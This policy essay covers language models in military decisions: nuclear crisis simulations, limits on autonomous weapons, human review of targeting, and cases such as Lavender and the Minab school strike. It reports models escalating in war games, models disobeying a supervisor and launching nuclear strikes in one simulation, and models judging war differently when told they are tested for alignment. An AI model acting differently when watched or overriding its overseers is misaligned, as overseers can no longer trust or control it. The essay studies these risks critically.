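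Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of crisis answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22% depending on the model. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of this gap may be sensible, because real nuclear doctrines differ. In the earlier benchmark, by contrast, the United States got the more forceful advice, but that benchmark used different models and questions.

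The models' answers were also inconsistent. All five answers to the same crisis prompt agreed only 43% of the time, and for 24% of prompts a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The most consistent model in crises, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was also the most likely to recommend nuclear use. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to the same questions, so nobody knows how often experts would contradict themselves.

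Their figure of under 2% and Payne's 95% are less far apart than they look, because one counts single decisions and the other counts whole games. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or roughly 31 decisions between the two players. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be

1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47%.

That still leaves a large gap, and 2% is the top of the benchmark's range. Most of the difference must come from somewhere else.

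### What could produce these results

GPT-5.2 recommended nuclear use almost never, sometimes or almost always, depending on the experiment. In the third experiment, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), nine models advised a nuclear power on a single move against an opponent that could not retaliate, with 30 runs for each combination of model, scenario and language. GPT-5.2 recommended a launch in 93 to 100% of runs. The prompt stated that the leadership expected to win, and a launch guaranteed victory at no risk.

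This suggests that the rules and goals explain much of the models' behavior. The models pursued the goal that the researchers gave them, so the result is not specification gaming. None of these studies tested the effect of the rules and goals directly by running the same crisis under rules that reward restraint. Rivera and colleagues tried two other scoring scales, but they scored the actions afterwards and did not show the models the scores, so the choice of scale could not affect what the models did.

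The list of available actions could also distort the results. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) removed the list and let models answer in their own words. The answers were still inconsistent, and for most models, rewording a prompt without changing its meaning could alter the answer more than repeating the same prompt did. Jensen and colleagues kept their list but added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts. Models picked it in 12 of 64 crisis answers, usually to propose something close to a listed option with conditions attached. They picked it in 14 of 24 arms control answers, and all 14 proposed conditional cooperation, which the original list had left out. The list therefore seems to matter less in crises than in negotiations.

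Several teams tested the effect of prompt wording. In the CSIS benchmark, adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the rate of nuclear options by 4 to 8 percentage points for three of the eight models and had no significant effect on the other five. Touchent found a much larger effect from language. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. With the English prompt, adding an instruction to reason in English raised the rate to 93%, while an instruction to reason in Japanese gave 37%, so even a seemingly harmless sentence can change these rates greatly. Five of the nine models in that study launched in most runs whatever the language.

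Training text may partly explain why models escalate. Rivera and colleagues suggest that they do so because scholars of international relations write more about how conflicts escalate than about how they calm down. Nobody in these studies has tested this, which would require training models on different text. The Japanese results indirectly support the idea, since Japanese writing about nuclear weapons dwells on their victims, but Touchent could not inspect the training data. Later training clearly matters too, judging by the contrast between GPT-4 and GPT-4-Base, though some of the base model's nuclear strikes may reflect poor instruction-following more than aggression.

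Finally, a model may treat the exercise as a game, though the evidence for this is mixed. Rivera and colleagues told their models that actions would have real-world consequences, and the models escalated anyway. Lamparth and colleagues reminded GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that the players were only role-playing, and this had no measurable effect. But Touchent framed the launch decision as a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly.

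The newest experiment tests how models react to being told they are being assessed. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a war. The question came in 32 versions, with different forecasts of the war's chance of success, public support, military and civilian casualties and economic cost. Each model rated every version ten times with and without the added sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". The sentence cut average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's average fell. The chance of success had the largest influence on 17 models without the sentence, but civilian casualties had the largest influence on 12 when it was included, mainly because the chance of success had lost weight. Chupilkin does not claim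 that the models were deceiving anyone, and the sentence may have worked as a hint about the expected answer.

### What follows for restraint

All these experiments concern models that advise or decide at the strategic level. They are little help in judging a drone that recognises vehicles, because its software does not assess threats, alliances or a government's credibility, so opponents of autonomous weapons need other evidence.

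Even for strategic advice, a model's choices in a game may not predict what it would recommend to a real commander. A military staff would supply its own documents and instructions, ask follow-up questions, and perhaps ignore the answer. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, a researcher building on the King's College work argues that abstract games offer only limited insight into real escalation. The researcher is designing detailed scenarios around Taiwan instead. The most useful experiment still to be done would give some officers a model's advice during a crisis exercise and compare their decisions with those of officers who had none.

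The instability matters even if the scenarios are unrealistic. A planner who asks once and receives a recommendation for a nuclear threat can't tell that the same model would have advised against it on the next run. An easy restraint would be to ask several times, in varied wording, and show the commander all the answers. This would not catch a model that is consistently wrong, as Gemini appears to be from its record in the benchmark.

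The experiments also give reason not to rely on a model's own caution or an order to be cautious. GPT-5.2 looked restrained until the scenario changed, and GPT-3.5 fired more often after receiving priorities that included avoiding escalation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes another simulation in which models disobeyed a supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes, and stronger reasoning did not reduce the risk. A limit on a model's access, such as no connection to the system that transmits orders, holds regardless of how the model responds to a prompt.

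## Narrowing the system: limits on task, target, place, time and action

Narrowing a system means setting operating limits on its tasks, targets, area, running time, actions and access. Cutting a model off from the system that transmits orders, for example, limits its access. Armed forces have set operating limits on automatic weapons for decades, mostly on guns and missiles that defend ships.

### Phalanx and Aegis

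Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that US Navy ships have carried since 1980. It shoots at missiles that have got past a ship's other defences, when only seconds remain, so in automatic mode it detects, tracks and fires without waiting for a person. Its software does little more than check an object's speed and whether it is heading for the ship. The gun is fixed to the ship, is effective to about a mile, and stops firing when the crew switches it off or the magazine runs out.

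Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, controls long-range missiles that could easily hit an airliner, so its limits have to change with the ship's surroundings. Crews write rules in advance, such as one that lets the system fire automatically at anything flying low and fast towards the ship, and activate them only when the threat justifies it.

Narrow limits don't prevent every mistake. During the 1991 Gulf War, the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at chaff, a cloud of metal strips that the battleship USS Missouri had released to confuse an incoming missile, and several rounds hit the Missouri. The gun was doing the job it was meant to do, where it was meant to do it, but the chaff looked enough like a missile to set it off. Nobody died, partly because the gun fires small shells.

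Phalanx and Aegis also benefit from where they operate, since very few civilian objects fly towards a warship at the speed of a missile. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, reports in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that armed forces typically use autonomous weapons only against targets such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with an operator who can step in. Landmines are the main exception, because although a mine covers a tiny area, it may stay active for decades, and anyone or anything that steps on it can set it off.

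### Setting the limits

Suppose a brigade wants to destroy enemy howitzers across a river. The enemy jams radio links, so the brigade plans to use four single-use drones that find their own targets. Its staff might set these limits:

| Limit | Setting |
| --- | --- |
| Task | Destroy the howitzers that are shelling the bridge |
| Target types | Two models of tracked howitzer |
| Area | 5 km² around the suspected firing positions |
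| Running time | 20 minutes, enough to look at each object about twice |
| Number of attacks | Four, one for each drone |
| Actions | Search and attack, but not pass targets to other weapons |
| Data and tools | The drone's own camera and a stored map |
| On reaching a limit | Disarm and land in a chosen field |

The task comes first because the other settings depend on it. A task such as "destroy the howitzers" leads directly to a list of target types, but "gain control of the far bank" would leave a programmer, or the program, to work out what to attack.

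A limit on area works only if the drone can determine its position. The enemy may jam satellite navigation as well as radio, so when the position is seriously uncertain, the software should act as if the drone had reached the boundary. A limit on time is more robust, because jamming doesn't stop a clock. Time limits are also an old idea. A 1907 treaty requires drifting sea mines to become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lose control of them.

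Limiting the number of attacks also has a precedent in the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, which exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions. Each submunition must be built to detect and attack a single object and be able to destroy or deactivate itself, among other conditions.

Limits on actions, data and tools matter more for headquarters software than for a drone. For example, an AI agent that prepares target lists might be able to read three databases and write to one analyst's screen, but have no tool for sending orders to a drone.

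The staff also have to decide what happens when the system reaches a limit. A gun can stop firing, but a drone has to come down somewhere. The ICRC wants operators to be able to intervene and switch a weapon off. If a weapon doesn't allow this, the ICRC wants it to destroy or disable itself, with a backup in case that fails. Headquarters software can stop and hand over its list, but it should label the list as unfinished. Otherwise an analyst may assume that the area the software never reached is empty.

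### The Red Cross proposals

Someone who launches an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. The ICRC therefore argues that commanders must judge before launch whether every attack the weapon could make would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as it runs. A commander could conceivably do this for a weapon limited to 5 km² and 20 minutes, but not for one that attacks vehicles across a province for a week.

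The ICRC wants a treaty that bans two kinds of autonomous weapon: those whose effects users can't adequately understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the ICRC stressed in August 2026 that it does not want to ban all autonomous weapons. The rest would face limits on their targets, area, running time and number of attacks, and armed forces could use them only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. The ICRC has made these proposals since 2021. In *Autonomous weapons*, an early statement of the proposals, it said it understood them to be in line with what armed forces were already doing.

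The ICRC would allow autonomous weapons to attack only targets that the law treats as military objectives "by nature", such as tanks and military radars. A civilian bus becomes a military objective only while it carries troops, and a hotel only while soldiers are staying there. A drone that recognises the bus may be unable to detect that the soldiers got off an hour ago. Objectives by nature are also easier to recognise. An enemy submarine doesn't sound much like a merchant ship, but a utility truck that soldiers have taken over looks the same as one full of fleeing civilians.

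Earlier versions of the text on autonomous weapons that states are negotiating at the UN included this limit, but the draft report of July 2026 left it out. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes one line to restore it. Without that line, the general law of war would still protect the bus, but the text would not stop an army from sending an autonomous weapon to look for buses.

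The rule against use near civilians is much stricter than the rule about targets. Taken literally, it would bar the drone from attacking any howitzer that the enemy parks beside a farmhouse. But a rule about targets alone would allow the attack even if a family were inside the house.

### Estimating wrongful attacks

The ICRC says that the danger grows with the area and the running time, but gives no error rates. A rough formula shows how much each limit matters:

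expected wrongful attacks = civilian objects per km² × area × looks per object × false-match rate

A look is one occasion on which the program compares an object with its target profile, the description of what it may attack. The false-match rate is the share of looks at civilian objects that wrongly produce a match. Suppose there are 2 civilian objects per km², mostly farm machinery, and the rate is 1 in 1,000. If the brigade allowed its drones to search 50 km² and look at everything six times, the result would be

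2 × 50 × 6 × 0.001 = 0.6,

or three wrongful attacks in every five missions. With the limits in the table, it is

2 × 5 × 2 × 0.001 = 0.02,

or one in every 50 missions. The program is equally accurate in both cases. (The drones will also find fewer howitzers in a tenth of the area.)

The formula treats every look as an independent trial with the same chance of error. On that assumption, the wide search of 600 looks has a 45% chance of at least one wrongful attack. But real errors are rarely independent, and how that changes the estimate depends on what the errors have in common.

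A combine harvester that resembles a howitzer on the first look probably still does on the second. In the extreme case, where the result for an object never changes, the formula overstates the danger, because extra looks add no wrongful attacks and the wide search produces 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 of them.

Errors shared between objects are more worrying. Suppose the program errs only in fresh snow, which covers the ground on one mission in 100 and raises the false-match rate to 1 in 10. The average rate is still 1 in 1,000, and the other 99 missions would produce no errors to reveal the problem. But on the snowy mission, if the program looked six times at each of 100 civilian objects, it would falsely match about 47 of them at least once, because 100 × (1 − 0.9⁶) ≈ 47.

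This is the best argument for limiting the number of attacks. If errors were independent, a limit of four would rarely matter, because the wide search would exceed it only about once in 2,500 missions. In the snow, the limit would prevent more than 40 wrongful attacks.

The false-match rate may also not hold in the place where the system is used. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, give the example of a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. If the rate there were 1 in 20, even the tightly limited search would produce 2 × 5 × 2 × 0.05 = 1 wrongful attack per mission, more than the wide search at the original rate. Limits on area and time therefore can't make up for a program that doesn't recognise its targets.

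### Three ways to build a narrow system

Suppose the brigade also wants software that searches drone footage for howitzers and sends their positions to an analyst. The brigade could use a purpose-built model, a general model with restricted permissions, or a general model trained to refuse other tasks.

A purpose-built model takes in an image and outputs a position, a vehicle type and a confidence figure. It can't draft an order because those are its only outputs, and engineers can measure its false-match rate on thousands of images. But a narrow task does not guarantee predictable behaviour. Simmons-Edler and colleagues contrast modern learned models with the Harpy, an Israeli drone from the 1980s whose simple method of homing on radar signals makes it predictable. They also warn that repeatedly tuning a model for one setting can make it worse in others, including some covered by its original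 training data. The ICRC suspects that weapons using machine learning are too unpredictable to be lawful, especially if they can change after launch. An army can prevent such changes by freezing the model beforehand.

A general model with restricted permissions does the same job inside a layer of ordinary software. The model can request any action, but the software carries out only those on an approved list, such as reading the footage archive. This works even if the model misbehaves, provided the list has no loopholes. But it doesn't improve the model's reports, and a model with no access to weapons can still mistakenly put a combine harvester at the top of a target list. The limit is also easy to remove, since hurried staff could add a permission in an afternoon.

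Training a general model to refuse is the weakest way to narrow it. Users often find wordings that get round refusals, and a modest amount of further training can remove them. This is a particular problem for armed forces, because companies adapt commercial models for them by further training on military data. The simulated crises have also shown how much a small change of wording can alter a model's choices, although there is little public testing of refusals in targeting software. Refusal is still useful as a backup. If a permission list allowed any search of the archive, a model trained to refuse could still decline a search for ambulances.

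Cummings (2025), in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, goes further than any of these limits. She would bar generative AI, which includes language models, from controlling or guiding any weapon until researchers can model and predict its hallucinations, the false statements it presents as fact. Like the ICRC, she wants predictability, so a general model that made fewer mistakes than a purpose-built one would still be barred if nobody could predict when it would make them.

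### The case against commercial models

Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, argue against using commercial foundation models for intelligence and targeting at all. One of their concerns is that companies train these models partly on ordinary people's personal data, which they collect from the web or buy from data brokers. Information gathered to target advertisements can also help a military find someone, and developers can't or won't remove it from the training data. They therefore argue that commercial models give adversaries, as well as the US, a way to use consumer data in drawing up target lists.

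Khlaaf and her co-authors are also concerned about security. An attacker can sometimes recover a model's training data or build a copy of the model just by sending queries and reading the answers. If an army builds its targeting software on a commercial model, its enemies can study the same model for as long as they like. Khlaaf and her co-authors add that models built for a specific military purpose do that job better, and conclude that it may be necessary to insulate military AI from commercial foundation models. The AI Now Institute, which published the paper, contrasts commercial models with models trained only on military data.

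The security argument is persuasive. An army could keep enemies from querying its adapted model by running it on a closed network, but they could still look for weaknesses in the public model it was adapted from.

The argument about performance is harder to judge. The paper dates from October 2024, and general models have improved a lot since then. A small purpose-built model is still the obvious choice for recognising howitzers with a drone's limited computing power. But a model trained only on military data would probably summarise an intercepted conversation poorly, because models learn to handle language from huge amounts of ordinary text.

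The paper's own examples also show that avoiding foundation models is not enough. According to the paper, the Israeli systems Lavender and Gospel contributed to a large civilian death toll in Gaza, though neither is a foundation model. In its account, they were dangerous because they made error-prone predictions from personal data. A purpose-built model with the same task and data would have the same problem.

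### Are AI agents too broad for targeting?

In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, Davidovic (2026) argues against AI agents on grounds that would apply even if they were accurate and secure. She is mainly concerned with data fusion, which combines reports from many sensors into one picture. If a radar records a vehicle at 45 mph and a camera records one at 38 mph, an agent could work out that both probably detected the same vehicle. A commander could also tell the agent that one of several trucks may hold a hostage, and it would plan its own search. It is unclear how far armed forces have progressed with this, but Davidovic expects agents to spread because they are well suited to the work.

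In her view, four features make agents both useful and unfit for this part of an attack. First, the agent chooses when to collect more data and when to ask a person. Developers can write a rule that it must ask below a certain level of confidence, but a language model would still interpret the rule. Second, the agent interprets ambiguous reports, and nobody can fully trace how the model settled what a report meant. Third, it breaks its goal into smaller goals and reorders them, and may end up with something the commander did not intend. Fourth, its memory keeps changing, so it may treat two situations differently that look identical to an observer, who can't tell whether the agent knew something extra or made a mistake.

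For Davidovic, the minimal standard is that human judgment must be part of the explanation of why a strike happened. She argues that if an agent chose and combined the data, its choices explain most of the result.

Davidovic considers the objection that developers and testers exercise their judgment before anyone uses the agent. She replies that their intentions no longer explain much once the agent has rewritten the plan to suit new circumstances. She takes real-time supervision more seriously, but thinks that only another AI system could keep up with the agent. To the objection that a person still makes the final decision, she responds by comparing that person to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer left out his alibi. The officer's selection of the evidence explains the mistake, even though the prosecutor signed the papers.

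This comparison also suggests a reply to Davidovic. Prosecutors have always depended on the police to select evidence, and commanders on their staff to filter reports, yet few people would say that a commander with a staff exercises no judgment. Davidovic can answer that staff officers are human and that a court can question them about their choices. That is a good reason to worry about responsibility, but it doesn't show that agents make more mistakes. Someone who values human judgment only because it prevents errors could reasonably accept an agent if realistic tests showed that it made fewer.

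Davidovic considers a ban on such agents unrealistic, because many industries already use them and armed forces are investing in them. Among other measures, she calls for better testing and for parts of the control software that no language model interprets. The second proposal would narrow the system. Developers could program a point at which the agent must stop and wait, remove its ability to direct sensors, restrict it to a fixed sequence of steps and erase its memory after each mission. Each change would make the agent more predictable but less useful, and all of them together would make it close to the older software it was meant to replace.

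### Gradual widening

Operating limits tend to loosen after a system enters service. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), military institutions are used to writing rules for equipment, buying it and maintaining it, and did not plan for a software update a week later that lets the same equipment do much more. The article also warns that commanders in a hard war may come to see removing people from the process as a practical necessity, and do it before any formal rule allows it. The ICRC sees a similar but broader trend, from defensive systems towards weapons that actively search for a wider range of targets.

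A staff can loosen a system's limits in steps that each look harmless. Suppose the brigade's drones do well, and the staff enlarge the area to 10 km² and allow a third look at each object. Later they allow 20 km² and four looks, and finally 50 km² and six. The expected number of wrongful attacks per mission rises from 0.02 to 0.06, then 0.16, then 0.6. Each step multiplies the risk by less than four, but together they multiply it by 30. The staff would notice this increase if they compared each proposal with the original limits as well as the latest ones.

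### Narrow parts in a broad system

Several narrow programs can also add up to a broad one. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, the Pentagon reportedly used AI in Iran to recommend hundreds of targets, locate them, rank them and assess whether attacking them would be legal. Each task is fairly narrow, but together they cover most of a targeting staff's work.

An error at the start can pass through the whole chain. Suppose the first program mistakes a school for a barracks. The next program gives the building's correct coordinates, another ranks its value as a barracks, and the last checks whether attacking a barracks is lawful. The later programs all work properly, and their agreement may make the target look better confirmed than it is. Someone would have to check the original images again to catch the mistake. Testing each program separately would not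 reveal this problem, so the operating limits need to cover the whole chain.

### An area without a target list

An attack reported in June 2026 apparently had a limit on area but none on targets. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told *New Scientist* that ten autonomous drones had attacked Russian positions near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, about two years earlier. They operated in what he called "Terminator Mode", with no radio link and no video. "Everything that will be found there in this particular area will be dead," he said, as quoted in AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. Piloted drones later inspected the area, and the victims appeared to include "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026).

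The evidence for this attack is thin. As Small Wars Journal notes, the claim comes from Kokhanovskyy alone and Kyiv has not confirmed it. He described it as a single trial that his company has not repeated.

If his account is accurate, the drones had no target profile that could exclude a civilian vehicle, so any civilian object they found would count as a match. In the brigade's 5 km², with 2 civilian objects per km², that would mean 10 potential wrongful attacks, enough to use up all ten drones. The howitzer profile reduced the figure to 0.02. There may well have been no civilians in that part of the front, in which case the true figure was zero. But the drones could not check this, and no one who could have called them off was watching.

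An area without civilians can still contain people whom the law protects, such as soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. The ICRC points out that a soldier laying down a weapon and one preparing to fire may look much the same in sensor data. Because the Bakhmut drones sent back no video, it may be impossible to establish what the soldiers were doing when they died.

The Russian drone that killed three civilians in July 2026 had a limit on targets. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering, according to *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026). The ICRC's proposals would have ruled out the attack both because propane tanks at a petrol station are not military objectives by nature and because civilians were nearby.

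Ukraine officially bans drones from targeting people autonomously in the final stage of an attack, but it may soon relax this limit too. Tom's Hardware reports that other officials at the event where Kokhanovskyy spoke indicated that the government was discussing with defence companies how to do so.

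## Human approval and supervision: what they need and when they fail

Limits that confine a system to one map square can't show whether a building there is still a barracks. Armed forces mostly leave that judgment to a person, who either approves each attack or watches and can stop it. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. The person's control depends largely on what they can find out and how long they have to do it.

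### What a reviewer needs

Suppose a program proposes a strike on a building it lists as a barracks, and an officer has to approve or refuse the strike. If the officer sees only the program's summary, they can check that the summary makes sense but not that it is true. They need information from another source to check that, such as a recent photograph or a report from someone who has seen the building.

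The officer also needs time to look at the photograph and enough skill to read it. A formal right to refuse means little if superiors count strikes per shift and ask about every refusal. Screen layout can also discourage refusal. Talbert (2026) points out in *The Triage Trap* that approval becomes the default if questioning a target takes five clicks and approving it takes one.

If a program discards all but one plausible target before a commander sees them, even a skilled commander with plenty of time can only approve or refuse the one that is left. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, calls this the triage trap and distinguishes it from automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets and picks the wrong one because the program recommended it.

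Talbert saw something similar in a training exercise in which he played the enemy. His team's AI system was watching a hotel's cameras for a particular person, who left by a side exit with his head down and wearing a simple disguise. The system ranked that camera's footage low and promoted better matches from other cameras. Another sensor later suggested that the man had gone, so an analyst rewound the footage by hand and recognised his uneven walk. This is a single anecdote, but it shows why information from outside the system matters. The analyst could not have found the man by studying only the footage that the system promoted.

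Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, warns that a person placed at the end of such a process may be "ornamental", giving the appearance of control without affecting the decision. Supervisors who watch a system without approving its actions are in an even weaker position, because they may have only a short time to veto an attack.

### Meaningful human control

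Campaigners and diplomats call the control they want "meaningful human control", a phrase the British group Article 36 brought into use in 2013. Bode explains that the phrase initially referred to the last stage of an attack, when someone uses force. Researchers have since extended it to cover the people who design, test and evaluate a system.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions for such control. The tracking condition requires a system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts around it. The tracing condition requires that its acts can be traced to at least one person who designed or used it, understands what it can do, and appreciates their own moral responsibility for its effects.

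Neither condition requires a person to approve each shot. A captain who switches on a Phalanx gun because missiles are approaching arguably satisfies both, since the gun fires at things that fly like missiles and the captain knows what it does. A Phalanx stopped tracking its captain's reasons, however, when it fired at the Missouri's chaff. An officer who approves fifty strikes an hour may fail to meet either one. If a family moved last month into a building identified as a barracks, nothing in the process would respond to the change, and the officer might be unable to explain why the building was on the target list.

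The account usefully explains what approval is for, but it is hard to turn into a rule because both conditions are matters of degree. They don't specify how many facts a drone must respond to, or how well a commander must understand a neural network that its designers can't fully explain.

Kahn (2025) goes further in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, arguing that direct human control can make things worse. During a catapult launch, a US Navy F/A-18 pilot keeps both hands off the stick, because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably than even an elite pilot. Under the flight manual, pilots must "remain out of the loop" while watching closely. Kahn prefers the US standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", which leaves room for cases like this. But a catapult launch is about the easiest case for automation. Unlike a program that lists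 barracks, it relies on well-understood physics, engineers can test it over and over, and everyone on deck sees at once if it goes wrong.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose the program proposes 1,000 targets in a day. That is about as many as US and Israeli forces struck in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. If 20 reviewers each work a 12-hour shift without a break, the time for each target is

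20 × 12 × 60 / 1,000 = 14.4 minutes.

With 5 reviewers it is 3.6 minutes. Giving every target a full hour would take 84 reviewers.

If 10% of the proposals are wrong, the list contains 100 errors. Reviewers who catch half of them let 50 through, and reviewers who catch 90% let 10 through. Raising the share of errors caught from 50% to 90% therefore has the same effect as cutting the program's error rate from 10% to 2%, so the quality of the review matters as much as the quality of the program. There is little public evidence on how the share caught changes when reviewers have less time.

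A commander can't easily tell good reviewers from bad ones by their results. If 100 of a program's 1,000 proposals are wrong, a reviewer who approves them all without reading them is right 90% of the time. If the program improves until only 1% of its proposals are wrong, the same reviewer is right 99% of the time.

Careful reviewers also refuse valid targets. Suppose the reviewers who catch 90% of the errors also wrongly refuse a fifth of the 900 valid proposals. They prevent 40 more wrongful strikes than colleagues who catch half the errors and refuse nothing valid, but they also block 180 legitimate ones. During a war, the blocked strikes are likely to get more attention, because staff can count refusals the same evening but may take months to discover a wrongful strike.

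Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official whom O'Connor interviewed, says that armed forces mainly use these systems to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. He considers the time available for review "exceedingly small", so he expects mistakes.

### Evidence of automation bias

The largest experiment on automation bias in a security setting is Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). About 9,000 adults in nine countries had to identify aircraft, and could change their answers after receiving advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. People's reliance on AI also depended on the difficulty of the task, their confidence in themselves and how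 the system's testing was described.

If the pattern holds in armed forces, a short AI course could turn sceptical staff into credulous ones. But Horowitz and Kahn measured what people already knew instead of teaching a randomly chosen group, so their experiment can't show that a course would have this effect. The participants were also members of the public, and no lives were at stake.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) used higher imagined stakes. Participants briefly saw images of enemy fighters and civilians, decided whether to kill, and then heard a robot's opinion. The robot disagreed at random, so its advice was worthless, yet participants reversed their decisions in most cases where it disagreed and became much less accurate. The images were deliberately hard to identify, so participants had little basis for their own judgments.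 Few published experiments of this kind use trained targeting crews, and much of the evidence about soldiers comes from accidents.

The two Patriot shootdowns of 2003 are the best-documented example. On 23 March, a battery near the Kuwaiti border classified a British Tornado returning to base as a missile that homes in on radars. The aircraft's electronic identification did not register, and the crew of the battery had about a minute to decide. They fired and shot down the Tornado. Ten days later, another battery shot down an American F/A-18.

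A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, later found that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. The panel also pointed to the large number of friendly aircraft. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, while Iraq's air force stayed on the ground. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, so a system could look almost perfect in trials and still shoot down friendly aircraft.

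Talbert notes that the crews could see the evidence against the machine's classification, which makes this a case of automation bias rather than the triage trap. Better displays or more sceptical training might have helped them, but in the triage trap neither would reveal an option the software had already removed.

### Whether reliability makes people careless

In *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College commentary, Pfaff (2026) draws on work by the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues to argue that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable. People who only watch a display lose concentration and their own skills decay, whereas a system that often fails keeps them alert.

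Reviewers may plausibly stay more alert when a program makes more errors, but that doesn't by itself make the worse program safer. If a program is wrong about 100 targets in 1,000 and alert reviewers catch half of those errors, 50 get through. A better program that is wrong about 10 lets at most 10 through, even if its reviewers catch none. The worse program would be safer only if its reviewers caught more than 90% of its errors.

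Reliability does more harm through the decisions it encourages. If commanders trust the better program enough to let it propose 6,000 targets a day and stop checking them, 60 errors get through, more than before. Commanders may also remove the photographs and second opinions that used to catch errors, because these rarely change a decision.

Pfaff also argues that even an alert reviewer cannot check a forecast of the enemy's intentions the way an officer can, at least in principle, check whether a vehicle is a tank. Even the outcome may not show whether a plan was good, because a failed plan may have been the best one available. A reviewer of plans therefore has no answer to compare with the machine's and can only judge whether the reasoning is sound.

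### Lavender

The Israeli targeting system Lavender is the most discussed case of hurried approval. In April 2024 the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine*, citing six anonymous intelligence officers, reported that the system had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was male. Keating (2026) recalls in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that the magazine described personnel as a "rubber stamp" for a system that was wrong as much as 10% of the time.

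One person spending 20 seconds on each target could approve 1,000 in under six hours. Checking that a target is male also does almost nothing to catch the relevant mistake of confusing a civilian man with a fighter. If the report is right, the reviewers lacked both the time and the information to do better.

The Israeli military rejects this account. It says that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Both sides agree that the system exists, but the 20-second and 10% figures and the number of deaths caused by its errors depend on testimony or documents that outsiders can't inspect. The 10% figure is also hard to interpret because it reportedly came from checks by the military's own staff, who may have shared the assumptions built into the program about who counts as a militant.

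### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor gives the death toll as 156, including 120 children. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a UN mission counted 157 dead and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported at least 165 deaths. US officials have told several news organisations that American forces carried out the strike, but by late November the Pentagon had not published its findings.

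The school had its own website and stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. It had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Air Force Times.

Old data is the best-supported explanation. Officers at US Central Command created the coordinates using outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to a preliminary finding that *The New York Times* obtained and Futurism summarised. The Decoder, a technology site citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier. Others missed the analyst's note, and the military's systems did not exchange the information.

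AI's contribution is much less clear. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports senior officials as saying that Maven helped to identify top-priority targets and choose weapons for the campaign as a whole. That doesn't show that Maven proposed this building, but according to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that it did. Bloomberg's sources also said that an unreleased Pentagon review blamed overreliance on AI, alongside flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staffing cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's report, but its headline names AI as the only cause, which goes beyond the evidence. The sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* took the opposite view. In October David Petraeus, a retired US general, said he believed that a person had made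 the final decision.

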